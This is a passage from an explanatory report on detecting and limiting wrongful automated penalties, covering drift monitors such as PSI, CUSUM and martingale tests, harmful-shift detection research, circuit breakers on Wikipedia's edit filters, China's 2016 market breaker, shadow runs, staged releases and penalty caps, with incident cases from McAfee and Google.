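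Meta's regular figures don't resolve the dispute either. For the third quarter of 2025, Meta reported that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all posts, and also that about one in ten of its removals was wrong. The first figure looks far better only because it is a share of hundreds of billions of posts, nearly all of which Meta took no action on. A single error rate for all banned accounts would also make mistakes look rare. Meta (2026) reported acting against 692 million fake Facebook accounts in that quarter, so 100,000 wrongly banned people would amount to about 0.014% of the total.

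To test the users' complaint, Meta would have to publish a random audit of its bans for child exploitation, with the number of bans and a margin of error. An error rate near 1% would support Meta's view that mistakes are uncommon, while 20% would show that the petitioners were right. To test its claim about the new tools, Meta would have to run them, the old tools and human reviewers on the same random cases. The people judging the results shouldn't know which of the three made each decision, and Meta should report the errors by rule, language and type of penalty.

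The Oversight Board wants platforms to publish how many accounts they disable, broken down by rule, region and language. Those counts would show how many people each error rate applies to, but the Board's list doesn't include reversals or audit results. Meta already audits its content removals, and it could use much the same method for banned accounts.

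## Detecting a shift before the errors are confirmed

Audits and released payments measure wrongful penalties directly, but the results can arrive weeks or months late, and a faulty threshold can penalise many people in that time. An operator can see immediately what data is entering the system, what scores it produces and how many cases it flags. A sudden change in any of these is an early sign of trouble, and often the only one. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) points out that many detection methods need labels that usually don't exist yet.

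### Comparing current scores with a reference period

The simplest monitor takes a reference period in which the system worked well, sorts its scores into bands, and compares the share of cases in each band with the share now. The most common summary of the differences is the population stability index (PSI):

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_j (q_j - p_j)\,\ln\frac{q_j}{p_j}$$

Here $p_j$ is the share of reference cases in band $j$ and $q_j$ is the current share. A band adds a positive amount if its share has grown or shrunk, and nothing otherwise.

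Suppose the example platform flags accounts that score 0.9 or more, and innocent people change their habits as before, so that the false-positive rate rises from 0.1% to 1%. The scores might then look like this:

| Score | Reference share | Current share | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 95.0% | 92.0% | 0.0010 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 4.0% | 6.1% | 0.0089 |
| 0.9 and above | 1.0% | 1.9% | 0.0058 |
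| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.016 |

*Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (Ba, 2026) gives the usual reading of the index: below 0.10 indicates little change, 0.10 to 0.25 moderate change, and 0.25 or more significant change that requires action. By this standard the platform has nothing to investigate, although it is flagging ten times as many innocent accounts. The index covers the whole population, while enforcement affects only about the top 1%. An operator that also tracked the share of accounts flagged would see it nearly double.

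Ba argues that the usual cut-offs have no statistical basis, because the size of the index that chance alone can produce depends on the number of bands and the sample sizes. If nothing has changed, then with $n$ reference cases, $m$ current cases and $r$ bands, $\frac{nm}{n+m}\,\text{PSI}$ approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $r-1$ degrees of freedom. With three bands and 10,000 accounts in each sample, any PSI above 0.0012 is statistically significant at the 5% level, and 0.016 is 13 times that. With ten bands and 200 accounts in each sample, chance alone would push the index past 0.10 about 35% of the time. The same cut-off can therefore miss real changes on a large platform and raise frequent false alarms on a small one.

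The logarithm is also undefined if a band is empty in one of the samples, and *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) warns that a single rare band can dominate the index and set off false alarms. Ba recommends the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a related measure that remains defined when a band is empty and can't exceed $\ln 2$. It is less sensitive, though, which can be a drawback in an alarm.

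A two-sample test estimates how often two samples from the same population would differ this much, without using the index. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, compares the share of cases at or below each score in the two samples and takes the largest gap. In the table, 95% of accounts used to score below 0.5 and 92% do now, a gap of three points. With 10,000 accounts in each sample, chance produces a gap of more than about 1.9 points only 5% of the time, so the test would raise an alarm. With 1,000 in each, the limit is about six points, so a three-point gap would not raise an alarm.

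### How well two-sample tests work

In *Failing Loudly*, the standard early comparison of detection methods, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) altered the test images in two well-known datasets of small images in ten ways and counted how often each method detected the change at the 5% significance level. The alterations included adding noise, rotating images and removing images from one class. Some methods tested the raw pixels, but most first reduced each image to a few dozen numbers at most.

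The best method overall used the image classifier's output scores. It ran a separate Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each class's score, with a stricter significance threshold to account for the number of tests. This is convenient because an operator already has its classifier's scores. Averaged over all the alterations, the method detected 19% of shifts from 10 images, 47% from 100 and 79% from 10,000. When the experimenters removed images from one class, the alteration most like a fall in the base rate, it detected only 7% of shifts from 200 images and 70% from 10,000.

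Some of the shifts the detector found were harmless. In one test, the classifier was trained on photographs of objects taken from one side and tested on photographs of the same objects taken from the other. The detector correctly reported a difference, but the classifier was as accurate as before. The detector even found a shift, a slight difference in how the sixes leaned, between the standard training and test images of handwritten digits, which researchers had long treated as random samples from the same distribution.

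To separate harmful shifts from harmless ones, Rabanser and colleagues trained a second model to tell new images from old, then checked the original classifier's answers on the images the second model scored as most likely to be new. This required labeling only 0.1% to 1% of the images. A platform could similarly send reviewers the few hundred accounts that look least like last month's.

More recent comparisons mostly measure how soon a monitor detects a harmful change in a continuous stream of cases. This requires different statistics, because each repeated check is another chance for a false alarm.

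### Checking every day without constant false alarms

An operator that runs a 5% test on fresh data every day for 30 days has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm even if nothing changes. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) shows the same problem in a simulation that recalculates an ordinary statistical bound as data arrive. The bound was meant to fail at most 10% of the time, and its failure rate stayed within that limit when it was checked once but soon exceeded it under continuous checking. An operator can compensate by making each test stricter, but the tests then miss more real changes.

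A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is an old method for accumulating evidence from many checks. Suppose a platform normally flags 1,000 accounts a day. Each day it adds the number of flags above 1,050 to a running total, or subtracts any shortfall, without letting the total fall below zero. It raises an alarm when the total passes 200. If flags rise to 1,120 a day, a total that starts at zero reaches 210 on the third day and triggers the alarm. A daily limit of 1,200 would never catch this rise. A CUSUM will eventually raise a false alarm, so the operator sets the alarm threshold high enough to make the average time until one acceptably long.

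A martingale test lets the operator check for a shift after every case while limiting the chance of a false alarm. It works like a gambler betting that something has changed. The software scores how strange each new case is and calculates $p$, the share of cases so far that are at least as strange. If nothing has changed, $p$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The gambler starts with one dollar and bets that $p$ will be small, for example by multiplying the money by $1.5 - p$ after each case. A strange case with $p = 0.1$ turns a dollar into $1.40, and an ordinary one with $p = 0.9$ turns it into 60 cents. While nothing has changed, the bet is fair, and by Ville's inequality the chance of ever reaching $100 is at most 1%. The operator can therefore raise an alarm at $100, however often it checks. Starting from one dollar, fourteen cases in a row with $p = 0.1$ would be enough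 to trigger the alarm. Practical versions spread the money over several bets because the operator doesn't know in advance how the cases will change.

### Raising an alarm only when errors have increased

Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that an operator should respond only to shifts that make the system noticeably less accurate. Their method tracks an error rate, such as the share of penalties that are wrongful. Suppose an audit of last year's penalties puts that share at 10%, and at no more than 12% after allowing for sampling error, and the operator decides to tolerate an increase of five percentage points. As reviewers label a random sample of new penalties, the software keeps updating a lower bound on the current error rate, which stays valid however often it is checked. The software raises an alarm when the lower bound passes 17%. Whatever kind of shift occurs, the chance of ever raising a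 false alarm stays below a limit that the operator sets in advance.

In one experiment, researchers blurred images of handwritten digits, drew zigzags over them or moved the digit sideways. Only the sideways move consistently set off the alarm, although to a person it looks like the mildest change. The classifier had never seen off-centre digits. People's guesses about which shifts matter are evidently a poor substitute for measuring the errors.

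The method is slow because it needs labels, though they can arrive late. The version that allows for gradual drift is slower still because it averages errors since monitoring began, so a long good record hides a new problem. If 10,000 audited penalties had a 10% error rate and the rate then jumped to 40%, the average would reach 15% only after another 2,000 audited penalties. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a remedy that starts a new test at every point in time and acts on the first alarm, but its guarantee against false alarms is weaker. Large increases in error are quicker to detect than small ones, as *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows for a related method.

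*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that needs no new labels. A second model is trained to predict where the first will make large errors, and an alarm is raised when the share of cases with high predicted error grows. The second model can be quite inaccurate, because it only has to rank risky cases above safe ones. In tests on four datasets with artificial shifts, the method detected 83% of the harmful ones, and 11% of its alarms were false. On US census data, with real differences between states and years, it detected only 48% of harmful shifts, though 2% of its alarms were false. An operator could reasonably act on such an alarm, but the absence of one is weak evidence that no harmful shift has occurred.

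A few true labels can make a harmful shift much easier to detect. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that has another model label most of the new cases and uses a few true labels to correct that model's bias. In a test on images that grew steadily noisier, with one true label and 15 unlabelled images at each step, the error rate passed the tolerated level at step 600. The monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, and one that used only the true labels did so at about step 800. A third monitor, which used no true labels, never raised an alarm in the period tested. The model-made labels brought the alarm forward by only about 40 steps, so having some true labels mattered more. An operator that audits a random sample of penalties already has such labels.

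*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) runs two martingale tests side by side. One uses only the inputs. The other also uses the labels to measure how surprising the true answer is given the model's prediction. When the input test detects a change in the mix of cases, the software gives more weight to past cases that resemble the new ones. The second test raises no alarm if the new errors are in line with these reweighted cases. If it does raise one, the input test helps to explain why. Movement in both tests suggests that the new cases are unlike any past ones, while an alarm from the second test alone suggests that the same inputs now tend to have different correct answers.

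On three datasets in which that meaning had changed, the labelled test took an average of 116 to 190 cases to raise an alarm, compared with 537 to 803 for the Podkopaev and Ramdas method at the same false-alarm rate. The older method ran with a tolerance of zero. A higher tolerance would have made it slower but would also have let it ignore small increases in error, an advantage that a test of speed doesn't measure. Labels arrived immediately in these experiments, whereas with card payments the 116 cases could be two months old before anyone confirmed them.

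### Harmless shifts and alarm limits

On a big platform, almost any two weeks of data will differ. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) reports an argument by Du Pisanie and Visagie that testing whether a population has stayed exactly the same is too strict, because large samples make even tiny changes detectable. They propose that the operator choose a size of change that matters and test whether the actual change exceeds it. The review objects that, under this approach, a tiny further change can turn a "stable" population into an "unstable" one.

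The limit is also hard to set because the reference period, by definition, has no shift and so contains no examples of what the monitor should catch. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024) used the start of the COVID-19 pandemic as a test, dating the shift to 10 March 2020, when Massachusetts declared a state of emergency. The monitor missed 27 of the 479 windows after that date, but none of the 449 that remained when the study moved the date 30 days later. Each window covered 30 days, so the first ones still consisted mostly of scans from before the emergency. A long window gives steadier figures but can delay an alarm by weeks.

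### When the meaning changes and the data don't

Input monitoring can't detect a change of meaning that leaves the inputs the same. When the example platform began permitting half of what it had been catching, it went on making the same 99,900 flags with the same scores, so PSI would be zero. Input monitoring would also have missed the change in why people shared the hostage video on Facebook. The error predictor of Amoukou and colleagues wouldn't help either, because it estimates errors from the inputs.

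Some monitors can get more information from the scores if the operator makes an assumption. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020), for example, describes a method that detects a change in the base rate without labels, provided that violators and innocent people each look the way they used to. The operator can't confirm this without labels. When the operator changes its own rules, it already knows about the change, so it doesn't need a statistical test and can relabel a sample of old cases under the new rule before the rule takes effect. Changes in how the public uses something are harder to detect, and only people who look at current cases are likely to notice them.

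A flag count can also look normal while the inputs behind it change completely, which is why HMRC was slow to notice that it had accidentally searched five years back for absences. Comparing how long ago the absences had ended would have revealed the mistake immediately.

### Small groups disappear in the average

The Child Benefit figures also show that a badly treated group can have little effect on the overall error rate. Leaving out Northern Ireland would lower the rate for the whole rollout only from about 60.5% to 59.5%, because it supplied less than 4% of cases. Pooling data can hide shifts in the same way. *REDNET-ML* (2026), a study of software that predicts harmful algal blooms off Oman, found a PSI of about 0.79 across several coastal plants combined, but between 1.4 and 5.2 at the individual plants.

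Operators therefore need separate monitors for each region, language, product and penalty. *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to toxic comments. It compares the wording of new comments with old ones, but also tracks attacks on people's identity, the model's uncertainty, the toxicity scores it assigns, and how much toxicity it misses. An alarm from any one of these is enough to trigger retraining. In the paper's tests, the narrower monitors detected risks that the overall comparison missed. However, the system is designed mainly to catch toxic comments, and has no separate monitor for harmless comments wrongly flagged. An operator worried about wrongful penalties would have to add one and get labels for it.

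More monitors also mean more false alarms. An operator with 20 languages and five products has 100 combinations, and at the 5% level about five will raise an alarm by chance at every check. Ba suggests the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which adjusts the limits to keep false alarms to a chosen share of all alarms on average. Small groups remain hard to monitor because they supply little data. With only 500 accounts in each sample, the corrected PSI test would miss the shift in the table above, even though flags had nearly doubled. For a group that small, it may be better to have someone read the flagged cases.

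### Three rule changes with the same symptom

After detecting a change, the operator still has to find out what changed. A jump in accounts with no device history could come from a wave of new users or from a broken data feed. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, reproduce both kinds of change on old cases with known labels to estimate how much each is hurting the model's performance and how much a repair would improve it. In experiments on real datasets with simulated faults, separating the two generally improved the estimates. Most detection research stops before this step. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) notes that several recent methods, including those of Amoukou and Prinster, don't connect an alarm to any procedure for responding.

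*The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (Akhtyamov, 2026) shows how one symptom can call for different repairs. The study simulates a lender that screens 23,000 alerts about customers whose owners match a sanctions list, a list of politicians or bad press. At first, the lender should flag a case if the match is of a kind that counts and the owner's direct stake is at least 25%. Partway through, the regulator reinterprets the rule in one of three ways: it raises the threshold, stops counting some kinds of match, or measures the owner's stake through the whole chain of companies. Under the last rule, someone who owns 60% of a firm that owns 40% of the customer has a stake of 24%, so the lender should no longer flag the case.

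All three changes make the old system flag too many innocent customers. The study tests automatic repair in several versions. One can only edit the existing check, by changing its threshold or the kinds of match that count. Another can only replace the check with a different one from a library, and starts looking when false positives, as a share of reviewed flags, have been at least five percentage points above their old level for two windows of 500 cases in a row. A third tries edits first and moves on to replacements if they fail. These are the false-positive rates at the end, for changes of medium size, averaged over ten runs:

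| Rule change | No repair | Edits only | Replacement only | Edits, then replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher ownership threshold | 28.0% | 1.9% | 28.0% | 1.9% |
| Fewer kinds of match count | 36.9% | 3.7% | 36.9% | 2.0% |
| Stake measured through the chain | 27.4% | 27.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

The five-point trigger started a search after each change. For each of the first two changes, the search tried 360 replacements and found none that helped, because the lender needed only a small edit. For the third, no edit could express the new rule. The version with both options did well mainly because it could try the other kind of repair when one failed.

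Every version in the table had to test a proposed repair on old cases, relabelled under the new rule, before using it. Akhtyamov also tried accepting any repair that reduced the errors visible in the latest window. Reviewers in the simulation checked every flagged case but only 5% of cleared ones, so the easiest way to reduce visible errors was to stop flagging. When the new rule counted fewer kinds of match, false positives fell to 2.0%, but the system missed 79.7% of the cases it should have flagged, which an operator tracking only false positives would not have noticed.

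The stricter test rejected the right repair in half the runs for the largest change in how the lender measured stakes, because it allowed almost no new errors on old cases. When Akhtyamov left the old labels in place, the test rejected all 8,490 proposed repairs, including the exactly correct one 470 times. The study is a simulation without a language model, and its library already contained the right replacement, so real repairs would be harder to find. The lender's staff also knew the new rule and could write it as code to relabel the old cases, which many operators can't do. An operator whose users have changed their behaviour has to work out what changed before it can test a repair.

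## Circuit breakers, caps and staged release

A circuit breaker automatically suspends a rule as soon as a count, such as penalties per hour, passes a trip limit. The operator can then investigate with the penalties switched off. An alarm, by contrast, does nothing until somebody acts on it. The University of Michigan's hospital paused its sepsis alerts by hand, weeks after COVID-19 arrived.

Besides the quantity and the limit, an operator has to decide whether a trip halts every penalty the rule imposes or only the harshest ones.

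The rule may also keep flagging cases while the breaker is open (blocking all penalties). If those cases wait in a queue and the operator switches the rule back on, they all become penalties at once. Bank of America did something similar in December 2020, when it discovered that a fault had kept flagged accounts from being frozen for two months and then froze them together. It is safer to rescore the queue under the repaired rule and drop cases that no longer reach the threshold.

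Somebody also needs the authority to restart the rule. An automatic restart after an hour lets a broken rule penalise a new batch of people every hour, but if only a few engineers can restart it, enforcement may stay off for a whole weekend. Wikimedia, the foundation that hosts Wikipedia, had a similar problem with an emergency CAPTCHA (a test that screens out bots). During an attack by a network of bots, only staff who could change the live configuration were able to turn it on, according to Wikimedia's public bug tracker, Phabricator. Staff and volunteers broadly agreed afterwards that stewards, who are trusted volunteers, should be able to turn it on themselves.

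### What different triggers catch

Suppose the example platform's 99,900 flags are a normal month's total, or about 3,330 a day. The table shows what an operator would see after each of the two earlier shifts and during a spam attack that doubles the number of violators. As before, a fifth of wrongly penalised users and 2% of violators appeal, and reviewers decide every appeal correctly.

| Change | Flags | Share of accounts flagged | Appeals that succeed | Innocent accounts flagged |
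|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99,900 | 1.0% | 52% | 9,900 |
| Violators fall to 0.1% | 18,990 | 0.2% | 92% | 9,990 |
| False-positive rate rises to 1% | 189,000 | 1.9% | 92% | 99,000 |
| Violators double to 2% | 189,800 | 1.9% | 35% | 9,800 |

A breaker that trips at 5,000 flags a day would trip on the first day of the change in innocent people's habits, because flags rise to 6,300 a day. By then the system would have penalised about 2,600 innocent users. An hourly limit of 210 would trip within the first hour, after about 110 wrongful penalties, but it would also trip by mistake more often because traffic varies a lot over a day.

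Neither limit would trip when violators disappear. Precision drops in that case, but this matters less than it suggests because the platform penalises hardly any more innocent people than before. Adding a lower limit to the breaker would halt enforcement whenever offenders gave up, so a sharp fall in flags is a better reason for an audit than for a halt.

The spam attack is the harder case for a volume limit. It produces almost the same number of flags as the change in habits, so the breaker would switch off enforcement during the attack, when 95% of the flags are correct. A limit on the share of accounts flagged has the same weakness, but it allows for growth. If the platform doubles in size and nothing else changes, flags double but the share stays at 1%.

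The success rate of appeals does distinguish the two cases, at 92% after the change in habits and 35% during the attack. But appeals take days or weeks, and the rate depends on who appeals. Reviewers can get a faster answer by checking a random sample of 100 of the day's flags. They would find about 52 innocent accounts after the change in habits and about five during the attack. An operator can therefore let the volume of flags trip the breaker and make the restart depend on the result of a small audit.

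None of these totals will reveal a problem in one small group. If a country that normally supplies 30 flags a day suddenly supplies 300, the platform's total rises by only 8%. A separate limit for each country would trip at once, but it would also cause more false trips.

### The breaker on Wikipedia's edit filters

Wikipedia's edit filters have a working circuit breaker whose source code is public. The filters are rules, written by volunteers, that software checks against each edit before saving it. A filter can label an edit, warn the user, refuse the edit or, on some wikis, block the user's account. A filter with a mistake in its pattern could take any of these actions against every user.

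Wikimedia's *EmergencyWatcher* contains the trip condition. If $m$ is the number of actions that the filter has matched and $n$ the number that the software has checked, the breaker trips by default when

$$m > 2 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{m}{n} > 0.05$$

Three matches in 40 edits (7.5%) are enough to trip the breaker, but 4,000 matches in 100,000 edits (4%) are not. Requiring both a count and a share works better than requiring either alone. With only the count, any useful filter on a busy wiki would trip the breaker within minutes, and with only the share, a single match in the first 19 edits would be enough. Even with both, the breaker trips very easily on a small wiki and allows a very large number of matches on a large one.

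The breaker checks only filters changed within the last day. The settings table in an older edition of MediaWiki's manual, *Extension:AbuseFilter*, suggests the reverse, but MediaWiki later corrected the wording to match the code. Because of this limit, the breaker guards against a bad new rule but not against an old rule that misfires when conditions change. A breaker of this kind would not have caught SpamAssassin's date rule, which had sat unchanged until the arrival of 2010 triggered it.

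In Wikimedia's *EmergencyCache*, the counts start at zero whenever somebody changes the filter and accumulate until they expire a day later. The breaker is therefore slower to trip if the filter matches few actions at first. If a new filter matches none of its first 10,000 actions and then begins to match everything, it will reach 5% only after 527 matches.

Wikimedia's *FilterRunner* adds a further delay. It first carries out the filter's penalties, then checks the breaker, and then updates the counts. The match that takes a filter over its limit therefore still brings a penalty, and the breaker trips only at a later match. This hardly matters for a filter that refuses edits, but one that blocks accounts would block a few extra people.

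A tripped breaker also leaves the filter running. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *AbuseFilter throttled filter error message is confusing*, a developer who investigated the breaker concluded that "Filters never get disabled". The breaker stops only the actions that the software classes as restricted. By default, these are blocking a user or a range of addresses, removing a user from a group, and delaying a user's automatic promotion. The filter can still warn users and label or refuse edits.

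On many wikis, the breaker had almost nothing to stop. A participant in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Audit and set smarter defaults for wgAbuseFilterRestrictions* pointed out that Wikimedia's own wikis by default didn't let filters block people or remove them from groups. The request, which is still open, proposes that a tripped breaker should also stop a filter from warning users and refusing edits.

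Wikimedia Phabricator's *Automatically disabled AbuseFilter rule is not really disabled* (2017) describes a filter on the South Azerbaijani Wikipedia whose pattern began with a stray vertical bar. A bar means "or" in such patterns, so the filter looked for either the intended text or an empty string, which every edit contains. It matched 12% of actions, which tripped the breaker. The filter's page listed it as disabled by the software, but it kept blocking edits every minute. From 22 July to at least 13 August, nobody with fewer than 500 edits could change any page, including the talk pages where they might have reported the problem.

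12% seems low for a filter that blocked every new user, but experienced users, whom it didn't affect, presumably accounted for most of the activity. If the breaker had measured the share separately for new users, it would have been close to 100%, and the fault would have been hard to miss.

When the breaker trips, Wikimedia's *EchoNotifier* sends a message only to the person who last changed the filter. According to a note in the breaker's code, developers should still arrange to log trips somewhere. The message can also be confusing. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *'High rate of matches' notification is confusingly worded*, an editor quoted one that reported a high rate of matches "but no actions were automatically disabled", and asked whether the breaker had tripped.

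Anyone who can edit the filter can restart it by making any edit, even one to its notes. They don't have to fix anything or show that the filter now works.

#### Tripping a breaker on purpose

Offenders who know about a breaker can exploit it. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *Provide a button for quickly reactivating filters* (2017), a wiki administrator worried that spammers and vandals could break a filter's rule repeatedly until the breaker switched off the filter's account blocks. The administrator wasn't sure whether this had happened on Wikipedia, but later reported meeting people who tripped filters deliberately. On a quiet wiki, three or four bad edits from one person could be enough to trigger the breaker.

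The one-day rule offers some protection, because the trick only works on a filter that someone has changed recently. But once a filter has tripped, the only way to restore its full powers is to edit it, which gives vandals another day to trip it again. A proposed restart button would solve this by restoring the filter without resetting its age.

The administrator wanted a way to exempt trusted filters from the breaker. Others objected that one stray bar in a trusted filter could still make it match every edit, as had happened on the South Azerbaijani Wikipedia in 2017. A suggestion in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Emergency disable action count may be too low* seems better than an exemption. The breaker would count the users a filter affects instead of its matches, so a vandal acting alone would need many accounts to trip it.

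Wikimedia Commons, the foundation's media library, instead raised its limits to 25 matches and 30% of actions, according to Wikimedia Phabricator, because its filters against vandalism and copyright violations match so many uploads and edits that they kept exceeding the old ones. A filter matching 30% of all edits is probably broken, as the developer who had introduced the percentage limit agreed. But the higher limit would not have caught the filter that shut out the South Azerbaijani newcomers, which matched only 12%.

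A breaker can also fail without anyone noticing. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Unbreak EmergencyDisable and cleanup FilterProfiler API* reports that a code change had probably left the match count stuck at one. The breaker needs more than two matches to trip, so no filter could have tripped it until developers fixed the count. A broken breaker looks the same as a working one with no bad filters to stop. An operator can tell them apart by regularly testing the breaker with a deliberately bad rule in a test copy of the system.

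### China's stock-market breaker, January 2016

People may also change their behaviour as a limit approaches, without meaning to trip it. The best-known dispute about this concerns a stock-market circuit breaker that China introduced at the start of 2016, based on an index of 300 large companies in Shanghai and Shenzhen. The breaker stopped trading for 15 minutes if the index moved by more than 5% during the day, and for the rest of the day if it moved by more than 7% (Bank of Finland Institute for Emerging Economies [BOFIT], 2016).

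The breaker closed the markets on 4 January and again on 7 January, when, DW reports, the index reached the 7% limit one minute after the 15-minute pause. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening. The regulator's spokesman, quoted in Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016), denied that the breaker was the main reason for the slump but conceded that its "negative effect" had outweighed the positive one.

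The usual explanation, which economists call the magnet effect, is that investors who expect a halt hurry to sell before it and so trigger it. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models a market in which prices swing more and trading jumps as the limit gets near, which makes a halt more likely. The paper's data support the model's predictions. The paper also finds that a breaker can leave investors better or worse off overall.

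China's circuit breaker is weaker evidence for the magnet effect than its reputation suggests. *Do Circuit Breakers Impede Trading Behavior?*, a study of trading within each day, found no such effect between the 5% and 7% limits. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, found that the halts failed to calm the market and delayed prices' adjustment to news. Both problems can occur without a magnet effect. Analysts quoted by Fortune blamed limits that were too low and too close together. After a 5% fall, the index needed to lose only about two more points to reach the second. The breaker operated for only four days, so the data may never show whether it had a magnet effect.

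The comparison with enforcement is limited because investors could watch the index approach a published limit, and each stood to gain by selling before the others. Innocent users of a platform have no such incentive and rarely know that a breaker exists. Spammers might know and have a reason to trip it, and could send a flood of obvious spam to do so before starting their real campaign. China's experience offers a more useful lesson about restarting. The fifteen-minute halt didn't change people's reasons for selling, so the market fell again as soon as it reopened. Similarly, a faulty rule will trip the breaker again if the operator restarts it without finding the cause.

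### Testing a rule before it can penalise anyone

A circuit breaker trips only after the rule has harmed some people. An operator can catch many faults earlier with a shadow run, in which the rule scores live cases and logs what it would have done but imposes no penalties. Reviewers then check a random sample of the log.

The sample needs to be random because volunteered complaints miss most mistakes. During the live trial of ClueBot NG, a program that undoes vandalism on Wikipedia, one volunteer argued that the true false-positive rate must be higher than the stated 0.25% because newcomers would find the reporting procedure daunting (Wikipedia, *Bots/Requests for approval/ClueBot NG/Trial 2*). The reply was that the figure came from randomly chosen edits that people had checked, not from users' reports, which is a good answer for edits like those in the sample.

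Operators often read too much into a test that finds no errors at all. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ random cases is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and taking logarithms gives

$$n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3, \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

for small $p$. This is called the rule of three. With no errors in 300 cases, the operator can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 1%.

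For the example platform, that might not be nearly good enough. If the 300 cases are innocent accounts and the rule flags none of them, its false-positive rate could still be almost 1%, which would mean flagging about 99,000 innocent people. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take 3,000 innocent accounts without a mistake, and 0.1% still means 9,900 people. If the 300 cases are instead accounts the rule has flagged, and all are violators, the evidence is much stronger, because at most about 1% of flags are then likely to be wrong, or roughly 1,000 out of 99,900.

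The rule of three also assumes that future cases will resemble the ones in the test. A million emails from 2009 would have given a very tight limit on the error rate of SpamAssassin's date rule, and the limit would have been worthless on 1 January 2010. An operator has to repeat the test after conditions change, or continuously test a small random sample.

A shadow run also doesn't test the software that carries out the penalty. Discord's matching tool was supposed to pause a user's uploads, but a bug made it ban the account instead. A shadow run would have logged the same image matches but no bans.

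#### McAfee's test on the wrong machines

Test cases can differ from real ones even when nothing outside the company has changed. On 21 April 2010 the antivirus company McAfee released an update that mistook svchost.exe, an essential Windows file, for a virus. Marcho (2010), writing for Microsoft that day, warned that McAfee's software was quarantining the file and making computers restart repeatedly.

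eWeek's *Buggy McAfee security update takes down Windows XP machines* reports that McAfee at first said the update had "passed our quality testing". A customer's blog, 404 Tech Support (2010), gives the fuller explanation that McAfee's chief executive and an engineer later presented in person. An experienced engineer had altered the test environment to match a government defence customer's computers, and nobody restored the standard one. The altered environment hid the fault, which affected computers running Windows XP with Service Pack 3.

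Both explanations can be true. The update passed a test, but the test no longer represented most of McAfee's customers. Scanning a clean copy of every supported version of Windows would have exposed the mistake, if someone had also checked that the list of versions was complete.

McAfee soon released a corrected update and instructions for repairing the damage. But a computer that keeps restarting can't easily download an update, so much of the work presumably fell to customers' own technicians. A mistake in the first release was especially damaging because the quarantine, though reversible, was hard to undo.

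### Releasing to a small share first

A staged release limits the number of people affected by a fault that testing missed. The operator applies the new rule to perhaps 1% of accounts, checks the results, and extends it in steps. Suppose the example platform releases a faulty rule that flags 1% of innocent accounts. In a first stage of 100,000 randomly chosen accounts, the rule would flag about 1,890 instead of the expected 1,000 or so. The operator would easily notice the difference, and the platform would have penalised 990 innocent people, compared with 99,000 in a full release.

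The accounts in the first stage should be a random sample, because a rule that works in one country may fail in another. A random 1% can still contain too few people from a small group to reveal a problem. HMRC's Child Benefit pilot included only about 130 flagged families in Northern Ireland, though even that would have been enough to show the high error rate there if HMRC had checked.

Someone also has to check the results between stages. Google Search attaches the warning "This site may harm your computer" to results from sites known to install malicious software. On 31 January 2009, a manual update added the entry "/" to the list of these sites, and the software treated the entry as matching every web address. The Los Angeles Times' *Google mistakenly warns that search results ‘may harm your computer’* (2009) quotes Google's explanation, "Very simply, human error".

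For most of an hour, almost every Google search result worldwide carried the warning, and anyone who clicked on one saw a second warning page. eWeek's *Human Error Caused Google Glitch* reports that the problem lasted from 6:30 to 7:25 a.m. Pacific time, while Virus Bulletin (2009) gives about 40 minutes. Virus Bulletin also mentions that Google's system was staggered. This may explain the difference, because if the bad list and its replacement reached users at different times, each user would have had the problem for less time than the whole episode lasted.

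Google released the list in stages, but the stages followed one another too quickly to protect anybody. A pause after the first stage would have helped. A simple automated check of each new list against a few hundred well-known harmless sites before release would also have helped, because the "/" entry would have matched all of them.

Both were operator errors. Staged release works well against such errors because they arrive with a change the operator controls. It does much less against a distribution shift, because a rule that is already running everywhere is exposed to the shift everywhere at once.

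### Caps on the number of penalties

A cap limits how many penalties a rule can impose in an hour, a day or a week. A rule that reaches its cap carries on at the capped rate or resumes in the next period, whereas a circuit breaker stops the rule until somebody restarts it.

A daily cap on penalties helps most when a fault produces a very large number of flags. If a bug made the example platform flag all 10 million accounts, a cap of 5,000 penalties a day would limit the first day's damage to 5,000 people. When innocent people's habits change, which produces 6,300 flags a day, the same cap would reduce wrongful penalties only from about 3,300 a day to 2,600. It would have no effect when violators disappear, because there would be fewer than 5,000 flags a day. If nobody investigates, the harm continues every day under a cap, so an operator should treat reaching the cap as an alarm.

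The operator could lower the cap to 3,500, just above the normal volume, but would then miss more violations during an attack. When violators double, the platform flags about 6,300 accounts a day, and a cap of 3,500 would leave some 2,800 without a penalty, most of them violators. Penalizing the accounts with the highest scores first reduces the number of violators missed if the scores are sound, but if a fault is giving innocent accounts very high scores, they will be penalized first.

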